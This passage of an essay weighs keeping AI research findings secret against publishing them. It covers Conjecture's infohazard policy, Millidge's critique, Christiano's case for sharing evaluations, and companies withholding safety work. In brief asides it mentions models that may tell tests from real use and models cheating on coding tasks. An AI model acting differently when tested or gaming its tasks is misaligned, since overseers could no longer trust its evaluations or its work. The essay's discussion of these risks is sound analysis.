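Interpretability's contribution to state space models is uncertain. The same interpretability researcher pointed out that people had long studied how models do on toy tasks, and that Mamba's designers had not used the measurements from Anthropic's paper. Others thought state space models might have reached the same point without interpretability. But *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, from Stanford, says the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models. The essay cites this link to defend interpretability against the charge that it is useless, which suggests that researchers outside the alignment community may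 see the same event differently.

Under Conjecture's policy, the induction-heads project would have begun as secret, because a theory of how transformers learn from context could conceivably lead to capabilities progress. But the paper contained no technique for faster training, so to justify keeping it secret, reviewers would have had to foresee that somebody would use it to repair a different kind of network. They would also have had to weigh that risk against the paper's value to alignment researchers, who were among its main readers.

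### Once AI does much of the research

By 2026, the leading companies were using AI to write most of their code and do a growing share of their research. It is hard to measure how much faster this makes them. Anthropic appeared to claim that its staff had become four times as productive, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* said that it was unclear what the company meant and that almost nothing was public about the survey behind the figure.

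If companies found new training methods four times as fast, they would rediscover a withheld finding in three months rather than the year used in the earlier calculation, and the expected gain from secrecy would fall from 0.8 days to 0.2 days. The real change is probably smaller, because companies still need computing power to test ideas, however quickly their agents produce them.

Who publishes an idea may also matter less. Thousands of obscure papers contain more tricks than any team of people could try, but AI agents can read the papers and test the promising tricks in small experiments. A sentence about idle examples in an appendix would then be riskier to publish than it was in 2022. News that Conjecture used a published trick would be less valuable, because a company could easily test the trick itself.

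A safety organisation also knows less about what companies have already discovered. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed whether AI companies would release models capable of doing AI research, half expected companies to keep such models internal and only 20% expected a public release. If companies do keep them internal, a nonprofit could spend years withholding a training technique that several companies' agents had found long ago.

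Secrecy is more valuable when a finding improves the AI doing the research, because the finding also speeds up that AI's later discoveries. The 3% in the calculation could therefore be too low for some findings.

### Millidge's account of what goes wrong

Beren Millidge accepted the case for secrecy when he entered the field but turned against it after seeing it in practice. His CV lists him as Conjecture's head of research from September 2022 to May 2023. He joined after the company published its policy, so he worked under it. However, he criticized norms in AI safety generally and didn't say which of the problems he had seen at Conjecture.

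Millidge mainly complained that nobody can check a claim about a secret. Someone who says they have a dangerous idea appears both brilliant and responsible, and colleagues can't show that the idea is old or wrong because they aren't allowed to hear it. He compared this to a market where nobody can bet against anything, so prices rise too high.

The person who had the idea may not check it either. A thorough literature search is tedious and seems pointless for an idea they have already decided not to pursue. Testing the idea would be capabilities research, which people around alignment often look down on. Millidge added that a gap in the literature often means only that several doctoral students tried the idea and failed, since researchers rarely publish negative results. People who never find out that their idea has already failed come to believe that dangerous ideas are easy to have.

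Inside an organisation, access to secrets can become a mark of status. Conjecture warned its staff against treating it that way, but Millidge thought this usually happens anyway, because managers tend to know more secrets and also decide what counts as one.

Millidge's most serious charge was that people can use secrecy as a tool of power. A leader can justify an odd decision by citing reasons too dangerous to share. Staff who can't compare notes may not notice a pattern of bad behaviour, and a manager can threaten a whistleblower with dismissal for breaking the secrecy rules. The critics of Conjecture's policy had a similar worry about how much only Leahy knew, but neither they nor Millidge cited a case of abuse there.

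People often propose sharing findings only within a small circle of trusted experts as a remedy. Millidge expected such a group to be overloaded with requests and doubted that it would have most of the important ideas. He argued that if later advances had been shared only with the machine-learning experts of 2012, almost everyone who has since contributed to the field would have been shut out.

Millidge's account is persuasive about incentives, but he gave no named cases or counts, so readers can't check how often what he describes happened. He also understated how much researchers give up when they label a project secret. At Conjecture, they lose feedback, publications and much of their conversation with friends about work, which should discourage some frivolous claims of secrecy. Millidge still supported secrecy in some cases, writing that someone who found a completely new way to train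 models 100 times as fast should generally keep it quiet.

### Christiano's case for sharing

The evaluation team that later became METR asked Christiano for his views when it was deciding how much to publish about what language models could do. He wanted it to share its tests, the results, and detailed descriptions of what AI agents did well and badly, even if that included small improvements in how to build the agents.

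Christiano thought ignorance about AI capabilities was more dangerous than faster progress. A company that underestimates its model may protect it poorly against theft, or wrongly assume that the model can't distinguish a test from real use. Governments are also more likely to act when they understand what AI can do. Christiano believed that a realistic improvement in public understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times the harm from faster progress.

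He expected those downsides to be fairly small because the people advancing AI already know what it can do. Outsiders learn much more from a published evaluation than an engineer would after working with the model daily.

Christiano also doubted that delay is worth much. He argued that if developers neglect an easy improvement now, they will make it quickly later, when they have more money and more reason to look. For AI agents, he guessed that speeding up progress by one day now would slow it by half a day later, though he found anything from 0 to 0.9 days plausible. He also guessed that an extra day of safety research would be worth about twice as much once AI is very powerful, because researchers could study the systems that actually worry them. By these estimates, the later gain for safety research would equal the earlier loss (−1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0).

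This affects the fourth link in the chain, where the earlier calculation counted half of any delay as useful because it valued every day equally. If later days are worth twice as much, the useful share falls to zero, and keeping the finding secret gains nothing however long the secret lasts. But Christiano thought this catching-up was more important for agents, which had attracted little investment in 2023, than for making language models more efficient. The idle-example trick improves efficiency, so delaying it would probably still have some benefit.

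The strongest reply comes from Tamsin Leake of Orthogonal, who thought, without being sure, that telling people AI is powerful does more harm by attracting builders than good by frightening everyone else. Leake argued that a single strong enough builder could kill everyone, while frightened people would find it very hard to stop every builder. If nobody advertises AI's power, the people who understand it will mostly be those who have thought hard about it, and they may be more careful.

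This is a good objection to publicizing an obscure technology, but it was stronger in 2023 than it is now. By 2026, potential builders did not need an evaluation report to learn that AI was powerful, but regulators still need to know what a particular model can do.

In another reply, a critic disputed Christiano's view that agents are an unusually safe way to build powerful AI because they would work through steps that people can read and check. The critic expected companies to train agents end to end on complicated tasks, which would make their behaviour much harder to audit. The success of reinforcement learning in models like R1 supports the critic on training methods, though R1 still writes out its reasoning. The critic still thought sharing information about capabilities was probably good overall.

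These arguments don't support publishing faster ways to train a model. One reader concluded from the post that it is good to share evaluations and their results, but not training techniques. A person could therefore agree with Christiano and still support Conjecture's list of presumptive infohazards.

### What unpublished safety research costs

MIRI expected secrecy to cost it feedback, recruits and donations. When large companies withhold safety research, other people bear more of the cost. *On closed-door AI safety research* calls it "safety hoarding" when a company does this for commercial reasons, and describes several consequences:

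- Each company needs its own team to solve the same problem.
- A company may release a model that a rival's unpublished method would have made safer.
- Outside researchers have to guess what companies are working on. They may repeat it, or neglect a topic because they wrongly assume a company has it covered.

There is fairly good evidence that companies withhold safety work, though it comes mostly from individual accounts. A former OpenAI employee wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. An OpenAI researcher said that most of the company's research relevant to existential risk was published, while another former employee described pushback against publishing work that drew attention to such risks. Google DeepMind reportedly introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Two Anthropic researchers said that people there were largely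 free to publish but had to weigh the time it took.

Nobody seems to have counted how many projects different companies have duplicated, or identified an accident that a rival's secret method would have prevented. *On closed-door AI safety research* compares AI safety with self-driving cars, where a 2025 study found that companies treated safety data as a competitive advantage. One interviewee in that study described cars driving around the San Francisco Bay Area, collecting "the same data over and over".

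If keeping the idle-example trick secret delays capabilities by an expected 0.8 days, as the earlier rough calculation suggests, then secrecy is a bad trade when it delays alignment research by more than that. Withholding only the training code would barely delay alignment researchers. Withholding the tracing method could easily delay them by more than a day, since other teams might spend months reinventing it.

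Caution is often impossible to distinguish from commercial secrecy. Suppose a company finds a way to stop its models from cheating on coding tasks. Publishing the method would make other companies' models safer and also more useful to customers. If the company withholds the method, it can truthfully say that the method is relevant to capabilities, but it also keeps a competitive advantage. It may also have a practical reason for not publishing, such as nobody having time to write the paper.

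A company worried about misuse by the public could still share its method privately with other developers, so refusing to do so would suggest a commercial motive. Refusal isn't evidence of that motive when the finding speeds up AI development, because other developers are the people who would use it.

Some commercial incentives favour openness. One forum commenter argued that companies benefit from helping rivals avoid embarrassing failures, because a single company's failure can put customers off AI altogether. OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, as described in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). According to the same paper, sharing safety techniques would avoid redundant work and raise the minimum standard across companies.

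*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that companies publishing at the conference either meet a common standard when they claim a model is safe or make narrower claims. Under such a rule, a company could keep a dangerous test private, but it couldn't use that test to support a broad claim. An outside auditor could also read the unpublished research under a confidentiality agreement and report whether the stated reasons for withholding it are real.

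### Which findings are worth withholding?

The case for withholding is strongest when a finding has all of these features:

- It greatly speeds up training or AI research, and tests on large models confirm this.
- Other developers are unlikely to find it within a year or so.
- It comes in a form they could use immediately, such as working code.
- Alignment researchers lose little without it.

Few findings will meet all four conditions. The idle-example trick would be a good candidate for withholding if it still saved 30% on a large model, but it might fail the second condition because so many companies are looking for savings. Withholding the code is easier to justify than withholding the general idea, because the code would save a rival the most work and is the least useful part to other alignment researchers.

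An untested hunch is different. The researcher who opposed Millidge's test as a general rule pointed out that keeping quiet about a hunch and working on something else is also a good choice if the hunch turns out to be wrong. This makes sense for a few weeks or months while somebody searches the literature, but after that the team is hiding something it has no good reason to believe.

The hardest cases are methods that both help alignment researchers and reveal ways to improve training, such as the flattery team's tracing method. One proposal is to share such work freely within a network of people from several organisations who have promised not to use it to advance capabilities. That would reduce duplicated effort but still exclude newcomers, who Millidge thought would have many of the best ideas.

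Withholding is hardest to defend for evaluation results that show what a model can do, once details that would help an attacker are removed. It is also hard to defend for ideas that are already well known, and for safety methods that would prevent serious failures in other companies' models but offer little help in building more powerful ones.
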